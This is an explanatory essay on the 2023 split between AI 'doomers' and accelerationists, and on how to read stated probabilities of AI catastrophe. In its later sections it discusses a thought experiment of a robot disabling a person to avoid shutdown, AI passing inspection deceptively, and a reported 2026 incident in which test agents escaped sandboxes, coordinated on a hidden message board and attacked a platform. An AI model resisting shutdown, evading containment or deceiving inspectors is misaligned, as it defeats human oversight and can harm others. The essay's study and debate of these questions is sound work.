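# The 2023 split between AI "doomers" and accelerationists, and its effect on stated probabilities of catastrophe

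## What was the alarm of 2023, and what does a probability of AI catastrophe measure?

"p(doom)" is an informal name for a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. According to the Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, the term began as an inside joke in the late 2000s among rationalists, an online community with a strong interest in probability and AI. It was little known outside that community until 2023, when many AI researchers and executives said publicly that AI might end humanity. Others responded within months, some by demanding that AI development go faster. By the end of the year the two sides had names for each other, and people had begun to hear a p(doom) as a declaration of the speaker's side.

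The worry is about companies' attempts to build AI systems more capable than people at most tasks. Developers train such a system by adjusting it over many rounds until its behaviour looks right, rather than by writing in its goals directly, so it may end up with goals they didn't want. If it can also plan better than its developers, they may be unable to correct the mistake. A system that faithfully obeys its user might also help that user make a biological weapon. In either case there may be no second chance, which is why people who study the problem speak of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction, or a collapse or loss of control from which humanity never recovers.

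### The spring of 2023

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. As a reviewer in The New York Review of Books points out, AI had already been recommending films and filtering spam for years with little public or political interest. ChatGPT's release changed that. GPT-4, a much stronger model, followed on 14 March 2023.

The first organised protest came about a week later. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act quickly. The signatories were worried about propaganda and lost jobs as well as extinction, and asked, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" Elon Musk and the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak were among the early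 signatories, as Kahn reported in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (2023). The number of signatories later passed 30,000, but the laboratories did not pause.

On 1 May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, announced that he was leaving his part-time job at Google. He wanted to speak more freely about the dangers of AI, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*. Prakash (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, led with his regret over his life's work and his fear of "bad actors", while DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) gave more space to his advice that scientists make sure they can control AI before scaling it up further.

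The last step came on 30 May, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. It also notes that no leader from Meta had signed. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, later became one of the best-known voices on the other side.

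### What kind of number it is

Neither the letter nor the extinction statement contained a probability. Someone who put the risk of extinction at 1% and someone who put it at 90% could both sign the statement, since both might think even a 1% chance deserved priority. Individuals gave their own probabilities in interviews and posts. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page of quotations on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists one signatory's estimate as 50%, "given an undefined time period", and that of another, the AI governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, as 70%.

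Some probabilities are calculated from records. The Cosmos Institute's essay opens with John Graunt, a London merchant who in 1662 used parish death records to estimate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city would die before the age of six. Anyone with the same records could repeat the calculation. There are no such records for AI catastrophe, which has never happened and could hardly happen more than once.

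A p(doom) is therefore a degree of belief. A person who says 10% claims to be about as confident of disaster as of drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten. Such numbers are reasonable, and people often use them for elections and lawsuits. A forecaster who gives hundreds of them also builds a track record, since about a tenth of the events she called 10% likely should occur. A single estimate for an unprecedented event provides no such record, and a bet on human extinction would leave no one to collect the winnings. Outsiders can still examine the reasoning behind the number and check whether it fits the person's other beliefs.

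Before people can discuss a probability of AI catastrophe, they have to know which event it refers to. Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) lists several possibilities. The number could be the probability that AI kills everyone within 5 to 10 years, or within 80 to 200. It could also be the probability that everyone dies soon after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that matches people across most tasks), or soon after someone builds superintelligence, which far exceeds them. King adds that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means the chance that AI kills us at any point in the indefinite future. Two people may also be arguing about different underlying questions, such as whether today's language models can lead to AGI at all, or how hard it would be to give a superintelligence the goals its makers intend.

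A worked example shows how far this can move one person's answer. Suppose a researcher holds the following beliefs, and never changes them:

- There is a 30% chance that someone builds AI more capable than people within ten years, and a 90% chance that someone does so by 2100.
- If someone builds it, there is a 20% chance that humanity permanently loses control soon afterwards.
- If humanity loses control, there is a 50% chance that it goes extinct soon afterwards. Otherwise people live on without power over their future.

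If we leave misuse aside for simplicity, the probability of extinction by a given date is the chance that someone has built the AI by then, times the chance of losing control, times the chance that extinction follows. For the next ten years that is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 3%. The other answers are calculated the same way.

| What the questioner has in mind | Permanent loss of control, including extinction | Extinction only |
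|---|---|---|
| Within ten years | 6% | 3% |
| By 2100 | 18% | 9% |
| If someone builds such AI | 20% | 10% |

She could truthfully give her p(doom) as 3% or 20%. If a newspaper printed both, she would seem to have changed her mind substantially. Her numbers also depend on factors the table leaves out. They would rise if the question assumed that nobody made any effort at safety, and they might move if she relied only on her own reasoning, before allowing for the opinions of people who disagree with her.

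The confusion gets worse when two people compare their numbers. A commenter under King's post imagines Alice and Bob, who both think it very likely that AI will take power from humanity and are not particularly worried that it will kill everyone. Alice counts loss of power as doom and says 90%. Bob counts only deaths and says 5%, and adds that building AI is worth the risk. Alice concludes that they disagree about the facts, but they actually disagree about whether the outcome is acceptable. Conversely, the forum post *Taboo P(doom)* describes two people with the same p(doom), one of whom is thinking of mass death and the other of a slow disempowerment in which nobody dies and everybody may live quite well.

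The estimates reached the public anyway. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that millions of people learned in September 2026, after Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation post, that AI researchers routinely trade estimates of human extinction, with odds of "10%, 20%, sometimes far higher". A companion piece, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), did specify an event and a time span, AI killing off humanity within the next decade, but it gave the probability only as "non-zero", which is consistent with nearly every position in the dispute.

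A vague number can still be useful. The post *In partial defence of p(doom)* recommends the question as a quick way to decide what to discuss with an employee of a leading AI company. If the answer is under 1%, it makes sense to start with the basic arguments; if it is 80%, the conversation can skip them and turn to what the person should do. This uses the number to sort people, and it seems right for that limited purpose, because no choice of definition in the table above would move the researcher's answer from under 1% to 80%.

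### Doomers, decels and e/acc

People who give AI catastrophe a substantial probability (the concerned, for short) mostly did not choose the name "doomer". It is a largely hostile label, and supporters of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, did much to spread it. E/acc is an online movement that wants AI and other technology to advance as fast as possible. Dodds, in *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*, traces it to the summer of 2022 and a blogger who called himself Beff Jezos, later identified by Forbes as the engineer Guillaume Verdon. The name is a pun on effective altruism, a charitable movement many of whose members work on AI risk. Supporters apply "e/acc" to themselves, often in their social media profiles.

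Accelerationists also call their opponents "decels", short for "decelerationists". The term is broader than "doomer" because it covers anyone who wants AI slowed or regulated, including people with no opinion about extinction.

Journalists took up the vocabulary after 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, who returned within days. Eight hours after the dismissal, long before outsiders could know the board's reasons, an AI entrepreneur named Christian Lewis called it a "doomer terrorist opening salvo". A few months later, Ethan Zuckerman, writing in Prospect, presented the affair as an apparent debate between doomers and accelerationists. But one anonymous source, perhaps partisan, who was familiar with the board's thinking told Dodds that existential risk had played little role, and that the directors mainly feared Altman was putting himself beyond their oversight.

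Many people fit neither camp. Some of the angriest critics of the pause letter were researchers who study the harms AI already does, and who thought the signatories had drawn attention away from those harms towards speculation. They were not accelerationists, and many of them want regulation, which in e/acc usage would make them decels. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) discussed this quarrel between "AI ethics" and "AI safety", and warned that sorting people into two groups makes them easier to stereotype and hides positions that combine views from both. The warning applies at least as well to doomers and accelerationists. Skeptics, meaning people who think AI catastrophe is very unlikely or too speculative to estimate, may want faster development, or slower, or may not care.

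### Beliefs held and beliefs stated

Every published p(doom) is a stated belief, meaning what a person tells other people. No one else can directly observe the person's held belief, which is what they would act on if nobody were listening. The two may differ, because once a p(doom) can place someone in a camp, that person has reasons to state a higher or lower number than they believe.

Before the spring of 2023, when people's public estimates differed from their private ones, the public ones seem mostly to have been lower. Hinton left a job to say what he thought. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes the preamble to the extinction statement, which explained that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks and offered the single sentence as a way round the difficulty. An earlier and more exact example comes from the forum discussion of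 *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, where a commenter objected to the habit of publishing only the lower bound of one's estimate. The commenter granted that a low figure is easier to defend and may be enough to justify the action one wants, but said that readers never learn the real estimate and anchor on the lowest number in the range.

After the camps formed, people had reasons to misstate their estimates in other directions. King thinks many of the concerned now give a high p(doom) to signal membership, though he describes his post as speculation informed by a lot of arguing on Twitter. Someone with "e/acc" in their profile who privately estimates 5% has an equally obvious reason to say zero. This is called expressive reporting, which means stating a belief that is stronger than or different from the one you hold in order to show loyalty or make a point.

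The estimates of Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, show how hard it is to tell why a stated probability rose. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies quotes him as putting his p(doom) above 80% in 2023 and saying it had been about 20% two years earlier. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in between, and Dodds reports that ChatGPT alone led many AI developers to raise their estimates, so Hendrycks may have been responding to evidence. But over the same period, people worried about AI became a public movement with Hendrycks among its leaders, and like-minded people who talk mostly to each other tend to end up with stronger versions of the views they started with. Or he may have been more willing in 2023 to say what he already half believed in 2021. His two numbers are compatible with any of these explanations, or with a mixture.

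It is also unclear whether taking sides changed people's estimates or only how they used them. If the estimates changed, they should have moved towards 0% and 100% as the camps hardened. Surveys of researchers should show less of this movement than celebrities' public statements, since most researchers belong to no camp. If only the use changed, the estimates could have stayed about the same while listeners came to treat them as signs of which camp the speaker belonged to. The answer also depends on how the opposition grew. Its members may each have weighed the arguments, or the view may have spread as a cascade, with people adopting it because others had voiced it.

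## What did the accelerationists argue?

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) predates the alarm about AI that it became known for opposing. Its earliest known text is a newsletter that four pseudonymous Twitter users published in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. Two of the four, Beff Jezos and bayeslord, followed it on 10 July with *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), a list of short points that is the closest thing the movement has to a founding doctrine. They already opposed "AGI alarmists" and the part of effective altruism that was against building AGI, but the dispute was still between small groups online. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, e/acc caught the attention of better-known people as it grew, including the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of the startup incubator Y Combinator. The movement was clearer about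 what it opposed than about what it wanted, according to the same article.

Forbes identified Verdon as Beff Jezos in December 2023, and a voice analysis supported the match. Verdon posted a photograph under his own name the next day. According to Lonsdale in *Ep 76* of the podcast American Optimist, Verdon is a theoretical physicist who led work on quantum deep learning at Google X, Google's experimental laboratory, and then founded a computing startup called Extropic. Presumably he stood to gain if the industry grew quickly. His training explains why a movement about technology policy has a founding text about thermodynamics.

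### The argument from physics

The argument starts from a hypothesis that the physicist Jeremy England calls dissipative adaptation. When an outside source keeps feeding energy into a collection of matter, as the Sun does on Earth, the matter tends to settle into arrangements that are good at absorbing the energy and giving it off again as heat. The reason is that a change which gives off a lot of heat is hard to undo. Physicists have an exact result about this, the Crooks fluctuation theorem. Suppose a process produces an amount σ of entropy, which is roughly a measure of how far energy has spread out and become useless for work. Then, with σ in its natural units,

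probability of the process ÷ probability of its exact reverse = e^σ

If σ is 10, the process is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. For anything big enough to see, σ is so large that the reverse never happens.

From this Beff Jezos and bayeslord reason as follows:

1. The universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy.
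2. Living things copy themselves because more copies use up more free energy. Evolution is a special case of the first step.
3. Intelligence serves the same tendency over shorter periods, since it lets an organism spot patterns that lead to resources.
4. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources. Capitalism moves resources to whichever of them are most useful, so it is a form of intelligence too.
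5. The growth of civilisation, including AI, therefore continues a tendency that began with physics. People should help it along and not try to slow it.

The first step claims much more than Crooks's theorem does. The theorem compares a process with its own reverse, not with other things that might have happened instead. It implies that a burnt forest will not unburn, but not whether a living forest will burn or keep growing. The theorem also doesn't single out intelligence. A fire uses up a forest's free energy much faster than the animals living there, and the Sun produces vast amounts of entropy with no intelligence at all. The post *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* fairly describes the idea that thermodynamics favours ever more complex and intelligent life as "memetically sticky", though the idea may still be wrong.

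Still, much of the argument holds without the physics. Evolution is enough to explain why groups that are better at finding and using resources tend to outcompete groups that are worse at it. People worried about AI agree, and they fear an AI more capable than humans because they expect it to outcompete humans. The two sides disagree about whether that outcome would be good, which physics can't settle.

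### From "this happens" to "this is good"

Beff Jezos and bayeslord connect the tendency to their recommendation with the phrase "will of the universe", which e/acc aims to follow. Philosophers since David Hume have objected to this kind of inference, because a statement about how things are doesn't by itself imply how they ought to be. A reader made the same objection under the notes with a story about a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but declines, on the grounds that the universe wills her to die and her nutrients to go to younger organisms. The doctor then spends the appointment explaining how her body will help the soil. The explanation may be true, but it gives her family no reason to forgo treatment.

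An accelerationist could reply that the tendency is too strong to resist, so sensible people will go along with it. But then there is no need to accelerate it. If people can speed the process up, they can presumably also slow it down, so they need some other reason to choose between the two.

The more promising reply, which appears in the notes, is that more intelligence and more consciousness in the universe are good in themselves. The notes call for spreading "the light of consciousness" to the stars, and say that it will have to leave biology behind to get there. They express "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and compare people who insist on the human form to people who once put the Earth at the centre of the universe. They add that we would not be here if earlier species had been afraid of their successors.

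This is at least a moral position, and it doesn't depend on thermodynamics. Its weak point is that it assumes whatever wins the competition will be worth having. An efficient machine civilisation might have no experiences at all, in which case replacing humanity with it would end consciousness. The notes assert that "zombie" intelligences would be at an evolutionary disadvantage to conscious ones, but they don't argue for it. Nobody knows whether consciousness helps a machine to compete. Even if it does, a conscious winner could still be cruel, or care about nothing that people care about.

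The notes give no probability of catastrophe, and on this view it's hard to say what the number would refer to. Suppose two people agree there is a 30% chance that conscious machines replace humanity and go on to settle the galaxy. One thinks the loss of humanity is a catastrophe and counts the whole 30% towards her p(doom), while the other, a posthumanist who thinks of the machines as our descendants, counts none of it. The notes attribute posthumanism only to "parts of" the movement, and most people who put "e/acc" in their profiles have probably not thought about it this way. But a posthumanist's low p(doom) may simply mean that he doesn't mind machines replacing humanity.

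The notes also contain an argument against regulation that doesn't assume the universe has a goal. It rests on the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that the average fitness of a population rises faster the more fitness varies within it. Suppose half of a population leaves one offspring each and the other half leaves three, for an average of two. If offspring take after their parents, three quarters of the next generation belong to the more fertile type, and the average rises to 2.5. If everyone had left two, the average would have stayed at two. Beff Jezos and bayeslord apply this to economies. They argue that regulators, who work with crude models and poor information, slow improvement by making firms more alike. They add that centralised power does more damage when the people holding it are corrupt.

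This is a good argument for letting many firms try many things, as long as each failure stays small. A company that makes a bad product goes bankrupt, and its competitors learn something. The theorem doesn't cover an experiment whose failure kills the whole population, because that would leave no next generation to be fitter. So the theorem can't show that AI is safe to leave to the market unless we already know that AI can't fail that way.

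### Andreessen on code, Baptists and bootleggers

Marc Andreessen reached a far larger audience with an argument that used hardly any physics. He cofounded the browser company Netscape and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies. Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) appeared on 6 June, a week after the extinction statement. In *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*, Shin (2023) reported from a podcast interview that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington.

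Andreessen argues in his essay that human intelligence has improved nearly everything people care about, and that AI will supply much more of it. He predicts that every child will have a patient tutor and every scientist a tireless assistant. He denies that AI will cause mass unemployment, because cheaper production leaves people with money to spend on other things, which creates new jobs. The first risk he addresses is that AI will kill everyone, an idea he calls a category error. He writes that "AI doesn't want, it doesn't have goals", and says it is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He reasons that evolution primed animals to fight for survival, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control.

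But nobody's argument requires AI to be alive. A chess program has no feelings about winning, but it will still take your queen if you leave it undefended, because it selects moves that lead to a win, whether or not one calls that a goal. The worry about advanced AI is similar. A very capable system will usually do better at whatever it is working towards if it has more resources and nobody switches it off. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, and it applies to a system that is only code. Andreessen could have disputed it, for instance by arguing that developers will always notice bad goals in time, but he says only that people control AI. The writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, replied that chatbots were already inventing court cases, which nobody had designed them to do. He also noticed that Andreessen calls AI "infinitely compassionate" when describing tutors but treats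 it as mere code when describing risks. Jacobs himself sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he thinks Andreessen failed to show that there isn't one.

Andreessen's second objection is that the fear is unscientific. He asks what the testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that the danger was getting close. These are reasonable questions. No one can test extinction by experiment, and a theory that treated every harmless year as just a delay before disaster would deserve his scorn. But parts of the theory are testable, such as whether AI systems acquire goals that their developers did not intend, or resist correction when they do. The same standard applies to his own side's claim that "AI will never get out of control", which no experiment done today could confirm because it covers the whole future.

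He gives no probability. His objection that killer AI is a category error implies a probability of zero, while his objection that the claim is untestable implies there is no basis for any probability, even a very low one. He seems to think the question isn't worth a number. However, he does accept one of the routes to disaster. He says AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments do bad things, "no question", and he mentions biological weapons. He proposes enforcing existing laws and using AI for defence. Laws against murder work reasonably well because most murderers kill few people before the police catch them, but an engineered pandemic could kill many people before anyone was caught. Protection against one would therefore depend almost entirely on the defences, and he doesn't estimate how likely they are to work.

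Much of the essay is about motives. Economists describe some campaigns for regulation as alliances between "Baptists" and "bootleggers", after the American prohibition of alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they believed drink was ruining society, and bootleggers because they made money selling it illegally. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists really believe that AI may end the world, and the bootleggers are chief executives who want the government to license a few large companies and keep out startups and open-source competitors. He says the bootleggers usually win, and gives the example of the banking law that Congress passed in 2010 to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", after which the biggest banks grew bigger.

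Andreessen's warning about how regulation goes wrong deserves to be taken seriously. Large companies can afford compliance departments and small ones often can't, and several of the executives who signed the extinction statement run large AI companies. But while this matters for how a law is written, it doesn't help establish whether AI is dangerous. Andreessen partly concedes this when he allows that the sincere reformers he calls Baptists are sometimes right, and that questioning their motives is not enough.

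Andreessen then attacks AI safety researchers, saying that they "are paid to be doomers" and that AI risk has become an apocalyptic cult. The charge of self-interest fits some people badly. Hinton, for example, gave up a job at Google to speak out. Jacobs followed one of the links that Andreessen offered as evidence of people paid to attack AI, and found Stanford researchers who had reported many benefits along with some concerns. Anyone who discounts opinions by income also has to discount Andreessen's, because his firm makes money if AI companies grow without restrictions. He advises readers to process safety researchers' statements "appropriately", which amounts to judging an estimate by who is giving it. Readers who did this evenly would have very few people in the debate left to listen to.

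The essay ends with China, whose government he expects to use AI to control its population and to export it for the same purpose. He thinks the single greatest risk is that China gets ahead, so American companies should build AI as fast as they can. Of his arguments for speed, this is probably the hardest for people worried about AI to answer, because it can hold even if they are right about the danger. If somebody is going to build a risky technology, it matters who does. But winning the race doesn't help much if nobody knows how to control the technology.

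### "A form of murder"

Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) followed on 16 October. It consists largely of short declarations beginning "We believe", and it openly connects him with e/acc. He says he believes in accelerationism, which he defines as deliberately propelling technological development. He ends with a list of "patron saints" whose work readers should study, which begins with the Twitter accounts of Beff Jezos and bayeslord. He takes the idea of a "techno-capital machine" that turns markets and inventions into endless growth from the philosopher Nick Land, whom the notes also credit. Unlike the notes, he writes that the machine "serves us" and that people will always be the masters of technology, and he does not discuss consciousness moving to other substrates.

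His case for growth is based mostly on economic history. He argues that because population growth is slowing and natural resources are limited, only technology can make people richer in the long run. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that inventors capture about 2% of the value of their inventions and everyone else gets the rest. If AI is similar, the public loses about fifty times as much from a delay as the companies do.

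In the best-known line of the manifesto, Andreessen says that slowing AI will lead to deaths it would have prevented, and that these deaths are "a form of murder". Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and what about the lives that AI might end. 404 Media said that he was attacking a straw man, and expected to be called a "decel" for saying so. Fortune's first question dismisses his concern a little too easily, because the pause letter called for laboratories to stop training their most powerful general systems, and such a system may help to find a drug. A pause could well set back medicine even if nobody intends it to.

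Whether delaying advanced AI would save lives on balance depends on how much the delay lowers the probability of extinction. About 60 million people die each year. For a rough estimate, suppose that advanced AI would prevent a tenth of these deaths, so that each year of delay would lead to six million more deaths. Extinction would kill all eight billion people alive. Six million is 0.075% of eight billion, so a year's delay saves lives on balance if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. If AI would end death altogether, the threshold rises to 0.75 points. The threshold would be lower if the estimate included future generations, or if it counted years of life instead of lives, since many of the people medicine saves are old.

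Even on generous assumptions about medicine, the argument works only if delay would reduce the risk by very little. That could be true, since a pause might achieve nothing or might let less careful developers take the lead, and then people would die for no benefit. But knowing this requires estimates of the risk with and without a delay, and Andreessen gives neither. The closest he comes to a forecast is to say that techno-optimists believe in "not Utopia, but also not Apocalypse".

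Marc Andreessen's manifesto describes its enemies as bad ideas, not bad people. He says these ideas belong to a six-decade "mass demoralization campaign" whose names include existential risk, sustainability, social responsibility, the precautionary principle, trust and safety, tech ethics, risk management and de-growth. He thinks people who believe in them suffer from resentment, and that techno-optimists should help them escape it. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) pointed out that his firm has a written code of ethics and that he sat on the board of Meta, which employs a large trust-and-safety staff. This inconsistency does not show that his argument is wrong.

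A more serious problem is that the items on the list have little in common. Supporters of de-growth want a smaller economy. A bank's risk managers want the bank to make money without collapsing. Many people who worry about AI are enthusiastic about nearly every other technology, and some work at the companies building AI. Treating all of these as the same enemy implies that anyone who wants to slow one dangerous technology is against technology in general. Andreessen has a real case in nuclear power, where he thinks excessive caution prevented a great deal of clean energy. That example shows that caution can do great harm, but not that it is always a mistake, and he wouldn't call it one when it comes to keeping nuclear weapons from terrorists.

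Andreessen has not withdrawn any of these arguments. On 1 January 2026, his firm reissued *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, a podcast episode first released in October 2023.

### Buterin's defensive acceleration

The most useful reply to the manifesto came from Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the Ethereum blockchain, who agreed with much of it. His *My techno-optimism* (2023) came out on 27 November, ten days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Fortune (2023) described it as a 10,000-word response to Andreessen.

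Buterin begins with the benefits of technology. The First World War and the Spanish flu are both visible on a chart of life expectancy over the past century, but the overall rise is far larger. He thinks that even a decade of delay does enormous harm, and that American drug regulators are far too slow. Arguments for slowing technology make him "very uneasy". He shares these views with the accelerationists, but the rest of his essay sets him apart from them.

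But he doesn't believe that technology fixes its own problems automatically. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it, and solar panels became cheap after people spent decades worrying about the climate and paying for research. He says the "techno-capital machine" did not solve these problems. He argues that people have to choose which technologies to develop, because profit alone will not pick the right ones.

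Buterin and Andreessen disagree mainly about whether AI belongs with earlier technologies. Andreessen compares it to electricity and the microchip, and people who predicted disaster from inventions of that kind have nearly always been wrong. Buterin accepts that record but thinks AI may belong to a much smaller class, new kinds of mind, whose precedents include the origin of life and the time when humans surpassed monkeys. If that comparison is right, the failed predictions about technologies such as radio are poor evidence about AI, and what happened to monkeys is a reason for concern. There is no neutral way to choose between the two comparisons, and a person's choice will account for much of the difference between a very low p(doom) and a substantial one.

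Buterin says AI has a "serious chance" of overtaking human mental abilities, and that a superintelligent AI that turned against people might leave no survivors. He cites a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers on average gave AI a 5–10% chance of killing everyone, which he notes is about the same as a person's chance of dying from injuries and other non-biological causes. He also reproduces a chart of individuals' estimates, quite a few of them above 25%, but doesn't add his own. He calls the whole idea a speculative hypothesis with many steps, but one that has survived more than a decade of scrutiny and is worth worrying about "at least a little bit".

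He also fears outcomes that a p(doom) may leave out. People might survive as the pets of benevolent machines, cared for but with no say. Or a small group might use AI to rule a country permanently. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders, but an army of robots would obey. This second fear also makes him suspicious of safety proposals that put a few trusted people in charge. When he asked his social media followers whether they would rather give a monopolist control of a dangerous technology or delay it for ten years, large majorities chose the delay, whichever monopolist he named. His followers aren't a random sample, but many of them presumably like technology.

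His proposal is "d/acc", where the d stands for defence, and also for decentralisation, democracy and differential. The idea is to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them. Buterin divides them into four groups:

- Resilient physical infrastructure, such as satellite internet and ways to live without long supply chains, which would help people survive the aftermath of a war.
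- Protection against disease, such as air filtering, germ-killing ultraviolet light, early detection of epidemics and vaccines that local factories can make.
- Computer security, including cryptography that lets people prove who they are without giving up their privacy.
- Tools for judging information where people disagree about who is lying, such as Twitter's Community Notes, which shows corrections that users from opposing political sides approve.

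Effective altruists had already been discussing the principle as differential technology development, as Buterin acknowledges, but he gave it a name that sounded like the accelerationists'. He likes it partly for political reasons. He argues that Switzerland can maintain a weak central government in part because its mountains make it hard to invade, and that good defensive technology might make the same possible elsewhere. A world with clean indoor air and fast vaccines, for example, would have less need for lockdowns.

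*Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023) called Buterin's essay a synthesis of ideas that people often think are in tension. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours, an organisation close to effective altruism, particularly liked the essay and used the episode to promote a startup programme called "def/acc". Haig's *Vitalik publishes one-year retrospective on d/acc manifesto* reported that Buterin still defended the approach when he looked back on it in January 2025.

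Buterin's proposal has two difficulties. The first, which he grants, is that it's often unclear which technologies are defensive. An AI that finds flaws in software is as useful to attackers as to defenders, and which of them benefits more may depend on who gets it first. The second is more serious. In his examples of success, smog and the ozone layer, people saw the damage for years and then repaired it. He says that one version of civilisation's technology causes a problem and the next version fixes it, but extinction would leave nobody to make the next version. Filters and vaccines would help a great deal against a terrorist with a biological weapon, but rather less against an AI that was better at planning than the people who built the filters.

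Some people worried about AI could still accept nearly all of Buterin's programme. So could Andreessen, who had proposed in June using AI for "biological defense" and "cyberdefense". The two sides would disagree about what to do if the defences aren't ready in time.

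## What did the skeptical scientists and other critics argue?

Most of the scientists who rejected the alarm of 2023 did not share the accelerationists' interest in thermodynamics or the will of the universe. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, thought AI safety was an ordinary engineering problem. Andrew Ng, who cofounded Google's deep-learning group and the teaching company Coursera, thought the danger was remote and that big companies were exploiting the fear of it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thought the usual scenarios were incoherent. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender objected instead that talk of extinction drew attention away from people AI was already harming. Gebru and Bender are about as hostile to the accelerationists as to those who worry about extinction.

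### LeCun on goals and safeguards

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, with Hinton and Bengio. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he is the only one of the three who isn't deeply worried.

Yann LeCun made his main argument against fears of an AI takeover in "Don't Fear the Terminator", a 2019 Scientific American article he wrote with the neuroscientist Tony Zador. They argue that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate because the two went together in our own ancestors. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, but AI never went through it, so they argue that AI's intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. They add that even intelligent animals don't always seek dominance, citing orangutans, which live largely alone and whose females don't seek it.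 LeCun said much the same to the Financial Times in October 2023. Business Insider reported that he called fears of extinction "preposterous" and used Einstein as an example of a brilliant person with no wish to rule.

The best reply is instrumental convergence, which Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, illustrated with a toy example in a Facebook thread about the 2019 essay. Imagine a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. With probability q, a person nearby will switch it off before it finishes, and the robot has a button that would disable that person. If delivering the coffee is worth 1 and failing is worth 0, the robot's expected rewards are:

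- 1 − q if it leaves the person alone
- 1 if it presses the button

Pressing the button is better whenever q is above zero, however small it is. The robot needs no survival instinct to do this.

LeCun answered that nobody would be stupid enough to give a powerful machine such an objective without safeguards. He is right in the toy example, because if the designers subtract a penalty c for disabling a person, pressing the button is worth only 1 − c, and the robot leaves the person alone as long as c is larger than q. He added that designers could add more terms to the objective as problems came up, much as we use laws to restrain people, and that a second AI built only to stop a rogue one would beat it.

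But a penalty covers only what the designers thought of. This robot could still lock the kitchen door or disconnect its own off switch, and a more capable robot would have more options than anyone could list. LeCun also has in mind a different kind of AI from the one most companies are building. He has long wanted AI that plans towards explicit objectives within built-in limits, and he has since left Meta and founded his own company, AMI Labs. Today's language models get their goals from training, so they have no written list of objectives that an engineer could add to. His kind of AI might well be easier to make safe, but that won't help much if other companies build highly capable AI first using the current approach.

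LeCun's confidence also depends on how careful developers are. In a half-joking 2016 post, quoted in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser 2016), he wrote that a robot takeover would require "many stupid engineering mistakes", like building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine and no brakes. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The evaluation group METR (August 2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about such incidents. In his view, the agents did exactly what people had asked of them, and the fault lay with the "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the sealed-off environments that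 should have contained them.

He may be right about the cause. But he used to argue for calm on the grounds that a disaster would require stupid mistakes, and by his own account one of the world's leading AI companies has now made some. The incident does support his expectation that engineers will fix problems as they appear, since this one appeared while it was still small enough to fix. He told journalists in Seoul in October 2026 that developing AI under proper safety standards is safer than building jet aircraft, as 박 (Park, 2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*. He also said that AI improves gradually in many separate fields, so a superhuman AI could not suddenly appear and take over. But unlike a faulty engine, a capable AI system might behave well just because an inspector is watching, and then gradual progress would give less warning than he expects.

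### Ng and the uses of fear

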